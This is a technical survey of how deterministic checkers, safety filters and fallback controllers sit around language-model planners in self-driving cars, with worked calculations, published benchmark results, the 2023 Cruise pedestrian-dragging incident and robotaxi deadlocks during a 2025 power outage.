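Early designs called the model on a fixed schedule. *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes AsyncDriver, which combines the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a fast neural-network planner. The language model processes map data and route instructions such as "Turn right in 29.7 meters." It sends the planner a set of internal numbers rather than words, and the planner keeps using them until the next call. Calling the model every third frame cut computing time by nearly 40% and reduced accuracy by about 1%.

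Chen, Ding and colleagues tested the system on 279 difficult scenarios in nuPlan, running at 10 frames a second. Even with only one call to the language model per scenario, it scored more than a point above GameFormer, a similar fast planner without one. Route guidance changes little in 15 seconds, so it can still be valid after a long wait, but a judgment that the oncoming lane is clear is much less likely to be.

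Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ASSCG*, found that how often the language model should be called depends on the scene. Behind a long vehicle, AsyncDriver scored best when it called the model on every frame. It did best with a call every fiftieth frame when setting off at traffic lights, and with no calls in scenarios with high sideways acceleration. In one scene, the model's guidance made the driving worse between frames 25 and 40, and the car that called the model on every frame crashed.

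Ang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose one of three actions on each frame: query the model, reuse its stored guidance, or drop the guidance and use only the fast planner. The network receives a summary of the scene, a measure of the scene's similarity to the stored guidance, and the time since the last query. It first learned to copy the best fixed schedule for each training scene. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good driving and slightly penalized each query.

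| When the planner uses the model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | 62.05 |
| One query at the start, then reuse | 63.71 |
| Query every fifth frame | 64.27 |
| Query every frame | 65.00 |
| Trained network, without the option to drop guidance | 66.71 |
| Trained network, with all three options | 67.28 |

The trained network queried the model on about 19% of frames and reduced the average computing time per frame from 0.80 to 0.32 s. Querying every fifth frame took the same time but scored three points less, so choosing when to query mattered more than querying less often. Dropping guidance raised the score by about half a point, so more answers from a language model don't always improve the driving, even when computing time isn't limited.

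The evidence on late answers is weaker. Reusing an answer tests whether it stays useful over later frames, but in most of these runs the simulated car received each new answer immediately. Ang and colleagues also delayed every answer by three frames, which lowered the score only to 66.76, but three frames are just 0.3 s of simulated driving, less than half the 0.8 s that a frame with a query took on their hardware. If the trained network drops a correct warning about the truck, the layer below must still be able to stop the car.

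Hand-written rules are easier to inspect. Pal's software sets the query rate according to nearby road users, from no queries on a quiet street to one every second, every quarter of a second or every control step. But each answer takes about 5 s of simulated time, and a new query can't start until the last one finishes, so the three active settings all send a new query as soon as the model is free. Pal plans to shorten some queries to a single yes-or-no question, such as whether it is safe to pass a stopped vehicle now.

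### When the model is fast enough

In August 2026, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* still described the Alpamayo family as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes." In November the company introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with about 2 billion parameters for use in the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports a latency of 160 to 190 ms from camera image to trajectory on DRIVE AGX Thor, the company's in-vehicle computer.

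Part of the saving comes from generating less text. Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声*, a Chinese technology news article, explains that the model can output a special marker instead of a written explanation during routine driving. It still processes the images and calculates a path. The model learned when to use the marker from training examples, and NVIDIA has not described a separate component that checks whether a scene is risky. If the model misclassifies the truck scene as routine, it will skip the reasoning that the designers wanted from it.

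A latency of 175 ms removes most of the timing objection in the truck example. The car moves 2.6 m in that time and still has more than 1.3 s before it must start to brake. The path's 64 points are a tenth of a second apart, so only the first has passed when the path arrives. A tracking controller still has to steer the car between answers, but timing alone no longer justifies a layer that can overrule the model.

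Speed also helps with brief mistakes, because a model that answers five or six times a second can correct an error made on a single frame before the car has moved 3 m. But if the model mistakes the last truck in a queue for one making a delivery, the next image looks much the same and the model may well repeat the mistake. Answering faster does not fix this, because there is still no specification of when passing is correct.

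Test results for Alpamayo 2 Edge also show that a fast model can still drive badly. Leiphone reports that in 875 simulated scenarios, each run three times, the car averaged 15.15 km between events in which it caused an accident or left the road. At 15 m/s, that is about 17 minutes of driving. The scenarios are not a sample of ordinary traffic, so the result is not an accident rate for real roads, but the error rate is far too high for a model with final control over the steering and brakes.

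A fast model makes the deterministic layer's work easier. The scene changes little before the code checks each proposed path against it, so the code discards fewer answers as out of date. If the code rejects the first path around the truck, the model has time to propose several more before the car needs to brake.

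## Checking a proposed maneuver before the vehicle drives it

A checker accepts or rejects a proposed plan before the car drives it. It receives the plan, usually a trajectory, and a model of the scene, which lists the lanes and the position, speed and size of each nearby object. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff put a checker between the planner and the controller and run it on every new plan, because engineers can't check every situation in advance. Even if every measurement could take only 20 values, a street with five lanes and ten other road users could be in about 10⁸² different states. With the checker in place, engineers can change the planner, or replace it with a learned one, without certifying the planner again.

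A full check has four parts, usually in this order: whether the car can physically follow the trajectory, whether the area it sweeps stays clear, whether it keeps a safe following distance, and whether it obeys the traffic rules.

### Following the path and fitting along it

The physical test compares the trajectory with the car's limits on speed, steering and acceleration. Suppose the model proposes a smooth move 3.5 m to the left, into the oncoming lane. If the move takes T seconds, the sideways acceleration peaks at about 2π × 3.5 / T². That is 5.5 m/s² for a two-second move and 2.4 m/s² for a three-second move, so a limit of 4 m/s² rules out the two-second move. The test also catches large errors in the waypoints the model writes. If a wrong digit shifts one waypoint forward by 6 m, the car would have to drive 12 m/s faster for half a second to reach it.

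The swept area is all the ground that the car's body covers along the path. Pal's software, which screens paths before the language model chooses one, approximates this area with circles. It places a point at every meter of the path and blocks the path if, for any obstacle,

`distance from a point to the obstacle's center < w_car + m + w_obstacle`

Here w_car and w_obstacle are half the widths of the car and the obstacle, and m is a margin of 0.40 m plus 0.05 m for each m/s of speed. For a car 1.86 m wide passing a truck 2.5 m wide at 5 m/s, the path must stay at least 0.93 + 0.65 + 1.25 = 2.83 m from the truck's center, so a path 3.5 m to the left passes the check.

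The formula treats the truck as a circle 2.5 m across, so both ends of an 8 m truck lie outside the circle, and a path that clips a rear corner could pass the check. Using a rectangle instead fixes this. The formula also uses only each obstacle's current position. Pal's paths are about 48 m long, so an oncoming car 60 m away touches no point on them, and this check alone would let the vehicle pull out. Preventing that requires some assumption about how other road users will move.

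### A safe distance to the vehicle ahead

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such assumptions under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. No car can avoid every accident, because a car boxed in on a highway cannot escape a neighbor that swerves into it. RSS instead aims for a car that never causes an accident, and it turns the legal duty of reasonable care into formulas. The formula for not hitting the vehicle ahead is:

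`d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)`

- d is the smallest safe gap between the two vehicles (zero if the result is negative).
- v is the speed of the rear car, and v_f is the speed of the vehicle ahead.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b_min is the least it will brake after that.
- b_max is the hardest the vehicle ahead may brake.

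The first three terms give the rear car's stopping distance in the worst case, in which it speeds up until it responds and then brakes only at b_min. The last term subtracts the distance the vehicle ahead covers while stopping.

If v = 15 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car needs 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 = 39.75 m to stop. A vehicle ahead at the same speed needs about 14.1 m, so the safe gap is about 25.7 m. A stopped truck covers no distance, so the safe gap behind it is the full 39.75 m.

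With these settings, the check rejects a plan that looks reasonable. Suppose that at the start of the truck example, the car plans to hold 15 m/s for 1.5 seconds and then brake at a comfortable 3 m/s². It would begin braking 37.5 m from the truck, which is too close. Braking a quarter of a second sooner, at 41.25 m, keeps the gap safe at every speed and leaves the car 3.75 m behind the truck.

If the gap becomes too small, RSS gives the rear car ρ seconds to respond and then requires it to brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved this result again with a computer theorem prover.

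Engineers have to choose the value of b_max used in the proof, even though the car cannot measure how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. Their choice considerably changes the required gap when both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s.

| Assumed hardest braking ahead (b_max) | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25.7 m |
| 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| No limit | 39.8 m |

If b_max is too low, the car may follow too closely to stop in time. If b_max has no limit, the car must treat every moving vehicle as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values.

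### Everywhere another road user could be

Many planners predict one future for each road user, typically that it will continue at the same speed. The prediction says nothing about what happens if the driver does something else. Reachable-set checking covers every movement within stated limits:

1. For each road user, the code takes a range of possible positions and speeds, to allow for measurement error.
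2. It calculates everywhere that road user could be during each short interval, given limits such as a maximum acceleration.
3. It calculates the area the car itself might cover, including small steering errors.
4. It accepts the plan only if the two areas never overlap during the same interval.

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrates the method in test drives with a real automated vehicle.

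The reachable areas grow quickly. Pek and colleagues assume other vehicles can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s². The table applies that limit to a car now travelling at 15 m/s.

| After | Shortest distance covered | Longest, if it never exceeds 20 m/s | Longest, with no speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 11 m | 18 m | 19 m |
| 2 s | 14 m | 38 m | 46 m |
| 3 s | 14 m | 58 m | 81 m |

Over a long enough period, these areas can cover the whole road and leave no acceptable plan. Pek and colleagues reduce them by assuming that other drivers don't reverse, don't accelerate beyond a set speed and don't move into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. A two-lane street requires the lane assumption because any approaching car could otherwise enter the lane beside it. If a driver breaks one of these assumptions, the code stops applying it to that driver. The checker also examines only the first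 part of the plan and the prepared emergency maneuver that would follow it, because new measurements will soon narrow the possibilities.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting guarantee "legal safety," meaning that the car causes no accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. A driver who illegally crosses the center line could still hit the car.

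### Turning traffic rules into formulas

Code can check a maneuver against a traffic rule only after someone has stated the rule precisely. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) describe traffic rules as fuzzy and poorly defined, and express a set of them for dual carriageways in temporal logic. The tutorial *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025) treats formalizing the rules as joint work for lawyers, engineers and computer scientists.

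Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, use three German rules to check a language model's choices. One requires a gap large enough to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, which becomes a distance formula much like the RSS one. Another forbids abrupt braking without a reason:

`G(brakes_abruptly → braking_justification)`

The formula, where G again means "always", is useful only once someone defines what justifies braking. Lin and colleagues count braking as justified only when the car is carrying out its emergency plan. The remaining rule is the speed limit.

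Lin and colleagues give an example in which these rules conflict. A car approached an intersection at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster," and GPT-4o ranked three actions. The top-ranked action was to accelerate and move right, but that would have left the car with no collision-free position after 2.4 seconds. Keeping its speed and moving right would also have led to a collision. Slowing down in its own lane was physically safe but broke the rules, because the car was too close to the vehicle ahead to restore a legal gap without braking abruptly. The checker rejected all three actions, and the car made an emergency stop.

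Designers can rank the rules to settle such conflicts. Pal puts traffic law below protecting life, avoiding collisions and protecting pedestrians, but above completing the trip. Applied strictly, this ranking would let the car cross a solid center line to avoid a crash but not to pass a delivery truck, so it might wait where most drivers would go around. In Pal's current software, the traffic-law check only warns about red lights and speeding, though the route planner separately brakes for red lights.

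### Checking after the model answers, or before

*Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design that checks a maneuver after the language model chooses it. GPT-4 chose a lane on a simulated three-lane highway, and a model-predictive controller then searched for commands that would keep the car in that lane and clear of every position the other cars might occupy. If it found some, the software told the model that the lane had passed the check. If it found none, the software reported the problem and requested another choice. When no choice worked, the car kept its lane and braked.

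The car had no collisions in five drives of 300 control steps each. DriveLikeAHuman, an earlier language-model driver, crashed in four of its five drives. In a separate test of 17 lane changes, the car again had no collisions, while DriveLikeAHuman crashed in 47%. The difference isn't due to the checker alone, because DriveLikeAHuman also used a simpler controller that ignored the car's physical limits. Within Wang and colleagues' design, emergency braking contributed more to safety than the module that monitored the model's decisions and gave it feedback. When they removed the braking, 23% of lane changes ended in a collision. Removing the module caused no collisions, but fewer lane changes succeeded.

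Feedback also takes time. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, a check took 0.033 seconds on average, but GPT-4o needed 5.56 seconds to answer. A second request would add several seconds, so the researchers asked the model for three ranked actions at once. In recorded city traffic, at least one of the three was safe in 99.8% of scenes.

The same timings support checking maneuvers before the model answers. Lin and colleagues' software could check all 12 possible combinations of speed and lane actions in less time than the language model took to choose. Pal's design checks first, so the model never spends a long call on a path the code has already rejected, but it also can't choose a path the code didn't generate. A path that was clear when the model received the list may be blocked several seconds later, so Pal's software rebuilds and rechecks the paths 20 times a second and applies the model's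 choice, such as "change lanes left," to the latest paths.

*RAD-LAD* combines the two approaches. Its language model draws a path, and the software adds it, along with slightly shifted copies, to the candidates from a rule-based planner. A scorer then ranks them all. Roughly, the basic score is:

`collision × road area × minimum progress × (weighted sum of time to collision, direction, speed, progress and comfort)`

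The factors outside the parentheses multiply the whole score, so a comfortable ride can't easily offset a collision. When something such as a delivery truck blocks the lane, the scorer reduces its penalties for driving against traffic or outside the permitted area, which lets the vehicle pass.

On InterPlan, a set of simulated scenes with extra obstacles and traffic, the language model's planner scored 40 alone and the rule-based planner scored 72. Combining them raised the score only to 74. The model cannot veto a path in this arrangement either. If it correctly proposes waiting because the truck is in a queue, the scorer may still rank a rule-generated path around the truck higher because that path makes more progress.

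### Passing bad plans and rejecting good ones

A checker can mistakenly accept a plan that leads to a crash or reject a safe one. A stricter checker makes the first mistake less often and the second more often.

To pass the truck, the car spends five seconds in the oncoming lane and covers 40 m. An oncoming car is 150 m away and travelling at 15 m/s. RSS has a separate formula for vehicles approaching each other, which adds their stopping distances. If the car braked at 4 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s², the formula would require a gap of about 65 m at the end of the pass.

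| Assumption about the oncoming car | Gap needed | Decision at 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 15 m/s | 115 m | Accept |
| It may speed up to 20 m/s | 138 m | Accept |
| The RSS distance must remain at the end | 180 m | Reject |
| It may accelerate at 8 m/s² throughout | 215 m | Reject |

The checker has to accept or reject the plan before the other driver either holds speed or accelerates. If the driver stays at 15 m/s, the car finishes the pass with 35 m to spare, so the two stricter checks have rejected a plan that would have worked. If the driver quickly speeds up to 25 m/s, the two cars meet before the pass is complete, so the two looser checks have accepted a plan that ends in a crash.

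Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off on a simulated four-lane highway with dense traffic. They compared their checks with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver that has no formal check. Each row covers 30 runs, and the distances include only successful runs.

| Check | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Time in emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 95 m | Not applicable |
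| Most likely movements | 73% | 94 m | 7% |
| Most likely movements and traffic rules | 97% | 68 m | 25% |
| All possible movements | 100% | 89 m | 7% |
| All possible movements and traffic rules | 100% | 70 m | 27% |

Checking all possible movements prevented every collision in these runs and reduced the distance driven only a little. Adding the traffic rules made the car keep a legal gap more often, but it also drove about a fifth less far and braked hard much more often, partly because the simulator often started it too close to the vehicle ahead. A weak check does not always help. On a quieter highway, the check based on the most likely movements avoided collisions in 83% of runs, compared with 93% for DiLu.

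*AutoAgent0* (2026) found the same tradeoff with a learned planner that is not a language model. Adding a rule-based checker reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the share of routes completed successfully fell from 63% to 60% because the car often had no alternative when the checker rejected a plan. In a separate comparison, adding RSS braking to the same planner lowered its success rate from 64% to 56%.

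More accurate perception can reduce both mistakes. The checker can accept a bad plan because a pedestrian was missed, or reject a good one because of a false detection. When *AutoAgent0* added software to correct such errors, collisions fell further, to 0.050 per route, and the success rate rose to 74%. This correction matters more if the planner and checker share the same perception, since one missed object can cause errors in both.

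More careful calculation also helps. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) considers a car on a road with a no-passing sign. A simple method calculates everywhere the car could go and removes the illegal positions, but this can leave places the car could reach only by first breaking the rule. Removing those places too gives a smaller area that still contains every legal movement, so more plans pass without any loss of safety. Because computing time is limited, Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a rough, cautious calculation and refine it while time remains, so a plan that fails at first may pass a few milliseconds later.

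### Plans that pass every physical test and are still wrong

Suppose workers have closed the street beyond the truck with a "Road closed" sign but left an opening wide enough for their own vehicles. The model proposes driving through the opening. The car can follow the path, the swept area is empty, no vehicle is ahead and no other road user can reach the opening in time. Only a traffic-rule test could reject the plan, and only if engineers had written a rule about closed roads and the scene model recorded the closure. If the perception system detected the sign only as a narrow object beside the path, the checker would accept the plan. Wider margins would not help unless they made the opening too narrow.

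Missing rules can cause trouble even in ordinary scenes. The first version of the rules in *Commit2Drive* allowed the car to keep its speed when it was 8 m from the stop line at a red light. A reviewer noticed the mistake, and the team changed the rules. Someone has to examine the right scene to find such an omission, and that is less likely when the scene is rare.

The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks a model's trajectory against the model's own written description of the maneuver, rather than against physics. If the model writes that it will stop for the sign but draws a path that doesn't stop, the monitor can detect the contradiction. It can't detect a misunderstanding that shapes both the description and the path. For example, a model that mistakes the last truck in a queue for one stopped to make a delivery will write that it is passing a parked truck and draw a path around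 it.

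## Correcting an unsafe command and falling back to a safe controller

When a checker rejects a plan, the car still needs a command for the next control step, a few hundredths of a second away. The deterministic layer can change the unsafe command just enough to make it safe, or it can discard the command and switch to another controller. Engineers call both methods runtime assurance, in which software monitors a system while it operates and intervenes before it becomes unsafe. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, such software doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to verify safety again each time they change that controller. This suits a language model, which its developers may retrain often.

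### Changing the command as little as possible

A car may not have hit anything yet and still be certain to crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. A safety filter therefore has to keep the car in states from which it can still stop. For a car approaching a stopped truck, one function measures how much room is left:

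`h = d − d0 − v²/(2b)`

Here d is the gap to the truck, d0 is the gap the car should leave when it stops, v is its speed and b is the braking deceleration it can rely on. Since v²/(2b) is the stopping distance, h is the distance to spare. At h = 0, the car must brake at b immediately.

A filter that waited for h to reach zero would keep the car safe but would always brake as hard as it could. A control barrier function avoids this by also limiting how fast h may shrink:

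`dh/dt ≥ −αh`

If α is 1 per second, a car with 10 m to spare may use it up at no more than 10 m/s, and a car with 1 m to spare at no more than 1 m/s. The spare distance can approach zero but never fall below it. To apply this rule, the filter needs a limit on the car's acceleration u, which is negative when the car brakes:

1. The gap d shrinks at speed v.
2. The stopping distance v²/(2b) changes at the rate vu/b.
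3. Together these give dh/dt = −v − vu/b.
4. Setting this to at least −αh and solving for u gives `u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)`.

Suppose the car is 30 m from the truck at 15 m/s, with d0 = 2 m, b = 6 m/s² and α = 1. The spare distance is 30 − 2 − 18.75 = 9.25 m, so u can be at most 6 × (9.25/15 − 1), or about −2.3 m/s². The filter replaces a command from the planner to hold speed with braking at 2.3 m/s², but leaves a command to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged.

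The value of α determines how early the filter acts. The table gives the gap at which the filter first changes a request to hold 15 m/s.

| α (per second) | Gap when braking starts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.8 m |
| 1 | 35.8 m |
| 2 | 28.3 m |
| No limit on how fast h shrinks | 20.8 m |

With α = 1, the braking starts gently at about 36 m and builds to about 5 m/s². A lower α makes the stop gentler but interferes with more plans. Even with α = 1, the filter can override a good plan. If a planner brakes at a steady 3 m/s² to stop exactly 2 m behind the truck, the filter will require harder braking once the speed falls below 6 m/s. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts barrier functions with older filters that typically act only at the edge of the safe region, and combines the two approaches in a filter with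 a single setting for how aggressively it intervenes.

A real car has to steer as well as brake, and avoid more than one obstacle. The filter then uses a barrier function for each constraint and solves a quadratic program, a small optimization that finds the permitted command closest to the requested one. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed this method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. However, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the program may have no solution if safety constraints conflict with the limits of the actuators. Constraints can also conflict with each other. If the truck ahead requires braking at 2.3 m/s² and a van close behind allows only 1 m/s², no command satisfies both, so engineers must decide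 beforehand which constraint to relax.

The filter can also fail if its value for b is too high. On snow, the tires might manage 3 m/s² instead of 6, and stopping from 15 m/s would take 37.5 m. A car 30 m from the truck could not stop in time, even though the filter calculated 9 m to spare. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a general weakness of barrier functions, whose guarantees degrade when assumptions about the environment fail.

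A filter can adjust an unsafe command, such as by changing "hold 15 m/s" to gentle braking, but it can't correct a wrong choice of maneuver. If the model wrongly chooses to pass a truck that is waiting in a queue, no small adjustment to the steering will make the vehicle wait behind it.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Sha's Simplex architecture replaces an unsafe command from a complex controller with a command from a simple one. A decision module checks each command from the complex controller and switches to the simple controller if the command is unsafe. In a car with a language model, the complex controller is the model together with the planner that carries out its choices. The simple controller might only brake the car in its lane.

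The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the car safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, keeps the system in recoverable states from then on. A common way to time the switch, which the paper describes, is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the most that the state can change in one time step, and to switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

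Assume the simple controller brakes at 6 m/s² and should stop the car 2 m short of the truck. At 15 m/s, the recoverable region ends 20.75 m from the truck. If the decision module runs ten times a second and the complex controller can accelerate at 2 m/s², the car could travel 1.5 m and reach 15.2 m/s before the next check. The module must therefore switch at about 22.8 m. If the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, it must switch at about 25.8 m.

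A switch interferes later than a filter but more abruptly. If the planner keeps commanding 15 m/s, the filter with α = 1 starts to slow the car at 36 m, while the Simplex switch does nothing until 23 m and then immediately brakes at 6 m/s². But the simple controller can do something quite different from what the planner commanded, such as steering onto the shoulder.

For braking in a straight line, a formula describes the recoverable region. On a street with bends and moving traffic, engineers may not be able to calculate the region in advance, so the software can test each command as it arrives:

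1. It predicts where the requested command would take the car in one time step.
2. From there, it simulates the simple controller until the car reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still out of traffic.
3. If the whole simulated path is safe, it lets the command through.
4. If not, it applies the simple controller, which the previous check found to be safe from the car's present state.

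Simulating the maneuver at run time copes better with changing surroundings than a precalculated region, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* notes that the prediction may become less accurate as the simulated maneuver gets longer. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) allows for uncertainty by calculating the area each vehicle could reach. Its system switches to the safe controller if the car's area overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's area. Precalculated conditions need much less computing, but according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), they become overcautious when the certificates behind them are restrictive.

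*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* shows that engineers don't have to verify a backup controller beforehand if the system checks every maneuver at runtime. If the backup produces an unsafe maneuver, the system rejects it and follows the last maneuver that passed. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. In principle, a language model could propose a car's backup maneuvers under the same arrangement.

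### Giving control back

The decision module can return control to the planner as soon as the danger condition clears, but this may cause chatter, which is rapid switching back and forth. Suppose the module takes over 22.8 m from the truck. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car has slowed to 14.4 m/s and is 21.3 m away. The switching distance at that speed is 21.2 m, so the module returns control. The planner commands more speed, and the module takes over again at the next step. Passengers would feel the brakes pulsing, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* also warns of wear on the actuators. It recommends barrier-function filters as a smoother alternative, although *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chattering among the drawbacks of safety filters too.

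Hysteresis prevents chatter, or rapid switching between controllers, by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. For example, the module might take control at one distance and return it only when the distance is 5 m greater. A latch keeps the simple controller active until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the vehicle reaching a particular state or a person giving approval. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control once the system is both safe and stable.

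A strict release condition can keep the planner locked out after the car has stopped. With the 5 m buffer, the car brakes to a stop about 4 m behind the truck. That is only 2 m beyond the switching distance for a standing car, less than the buffer requires, so the planner stays locked out until the truck leaves. A standing car therefore needs its own release condition. With a language model above the planner, that condition should also require a new answer based on images from after the takeover, since the last answer may have caused the takeover.

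### What aviation has learned

Runtime assurance has already saved lives in aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The F-16 version doesn't need complex planning because it always performs this same maneuver, which pilots know from their training.

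*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection against collisions. The developers therefore had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on these flights, the developers decided that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance.

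ASTM International, a standards body, has turned this kind of design into a standard, F3269. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) divides the safeguard into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. It is intended mainly for uncrewed aircraft, as a way to accept functions that cannot be certified by conventional means, and one of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot. It also lets developers change the uncertified function after the aircraft's first approval with little recertification.

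A carmaker can use this structure, but the standard doesn't specify what a car's recovery function should do. Pulling up is almost always right for an F-16 diving at the ground, but a car usually recovers by stopping, and whether that is right depends on where it stops.

### Stopping is not always safe

When a self-driving car can't continue its trip, it tries to reach a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that SAE J3016, which defines the term, excludes safety from its scope. For example, a car stopped on a railway crossing, or just past a bend on a fast road, could meet the definition.

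Pal plans to replace the plain stop in Patronus with a choice among the available maneuvers. The software would first compare the most important rule each maneuver would break, and then the deceleration it would need:

`a = v² / (2 × gap to the nearest obstacle on that path)`

At 15 m/s, a car must brake at 5.6 m/s² to stop behind a truck 20 m ahead. Pulling onto a shoulder with 45 m free requires only 2.5 m/s², so if neither maneuver breaks an important rule, the car would choose the shoulder. However, the calculation includes only obstacles the car has detected, so moving onto the shoulder risks hitting one it has missed.

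### A fallback that made a crash worse

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) filed two documents with California's utilities regulator: an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman combined the two into a timeline.

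| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 5.8 s | It detects wheel slip and begins to slow |
| 8.8 s | It stops, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |

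A safety function gave the order to move. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem determined after each crash whether the car should pull over or stay where it was. It misclassified this crash as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the car did not recognize that it was already in the outermost lane. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The fallback worked as designed but relied on a false description of the scene, which can also cause a checker to approve a bad plan.

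The car had evidence that could have corrected the description. According to Koopman, a side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them after the collision. Her body resisted the car's motion and caused the wheel slip that ended the maneuver. Without that slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled 950 units of the driving software and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. It reported that the car would have stayed still with the new software. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, described the danger as additional vehicle movement, which can increase injuries or cause another crash.

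Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for remote staff, who connected within seconds. He also suspects that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. He recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be underneath it.

Aircraft designers use an interlock monitor to block a recovery maneuver that is normally safe but would be dangerous in the present circumstances, for example because the aircraft is physically attached to something. A car could use a similar rule that stops any automatic fallback from releasing the brakes if the car has hit something or has lost track of a person who was close by. The rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after a harmless bump, but that is much less serious than dragging someone.

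### When a cautious car cannot resume

Caution can also leave a car in deadlock, stopped and unable to continue even though nothing is broken. Researchers who study robots in crowds call this the freezing robot problem. A safety filter alone can cause it. Suppose the planner keeps commanding 15 m/s, and the filter keeps reducing that speed until the car stops 2 m behind the truck. The car will stay there as long as the truck does. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyzes such "undesired equilibria," along with cases in which the filter makes a system cycle endlessly.

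A car may also stop because it is waiting for help. Waymo's robotaxis treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. During a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the outage caused a spike in these requests, creating a backlog that delayed some cars and added to the congestion. Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, and Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the company planned an update to let the cars cross such intersections "more decisively." A commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars may have to move first.

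Asking a person works well when one car is stuck behind a truck, but badly when the same event stops hundreds of cars, because they all compete for the same staff. This is the best argument for giving each car some ability to free itself.

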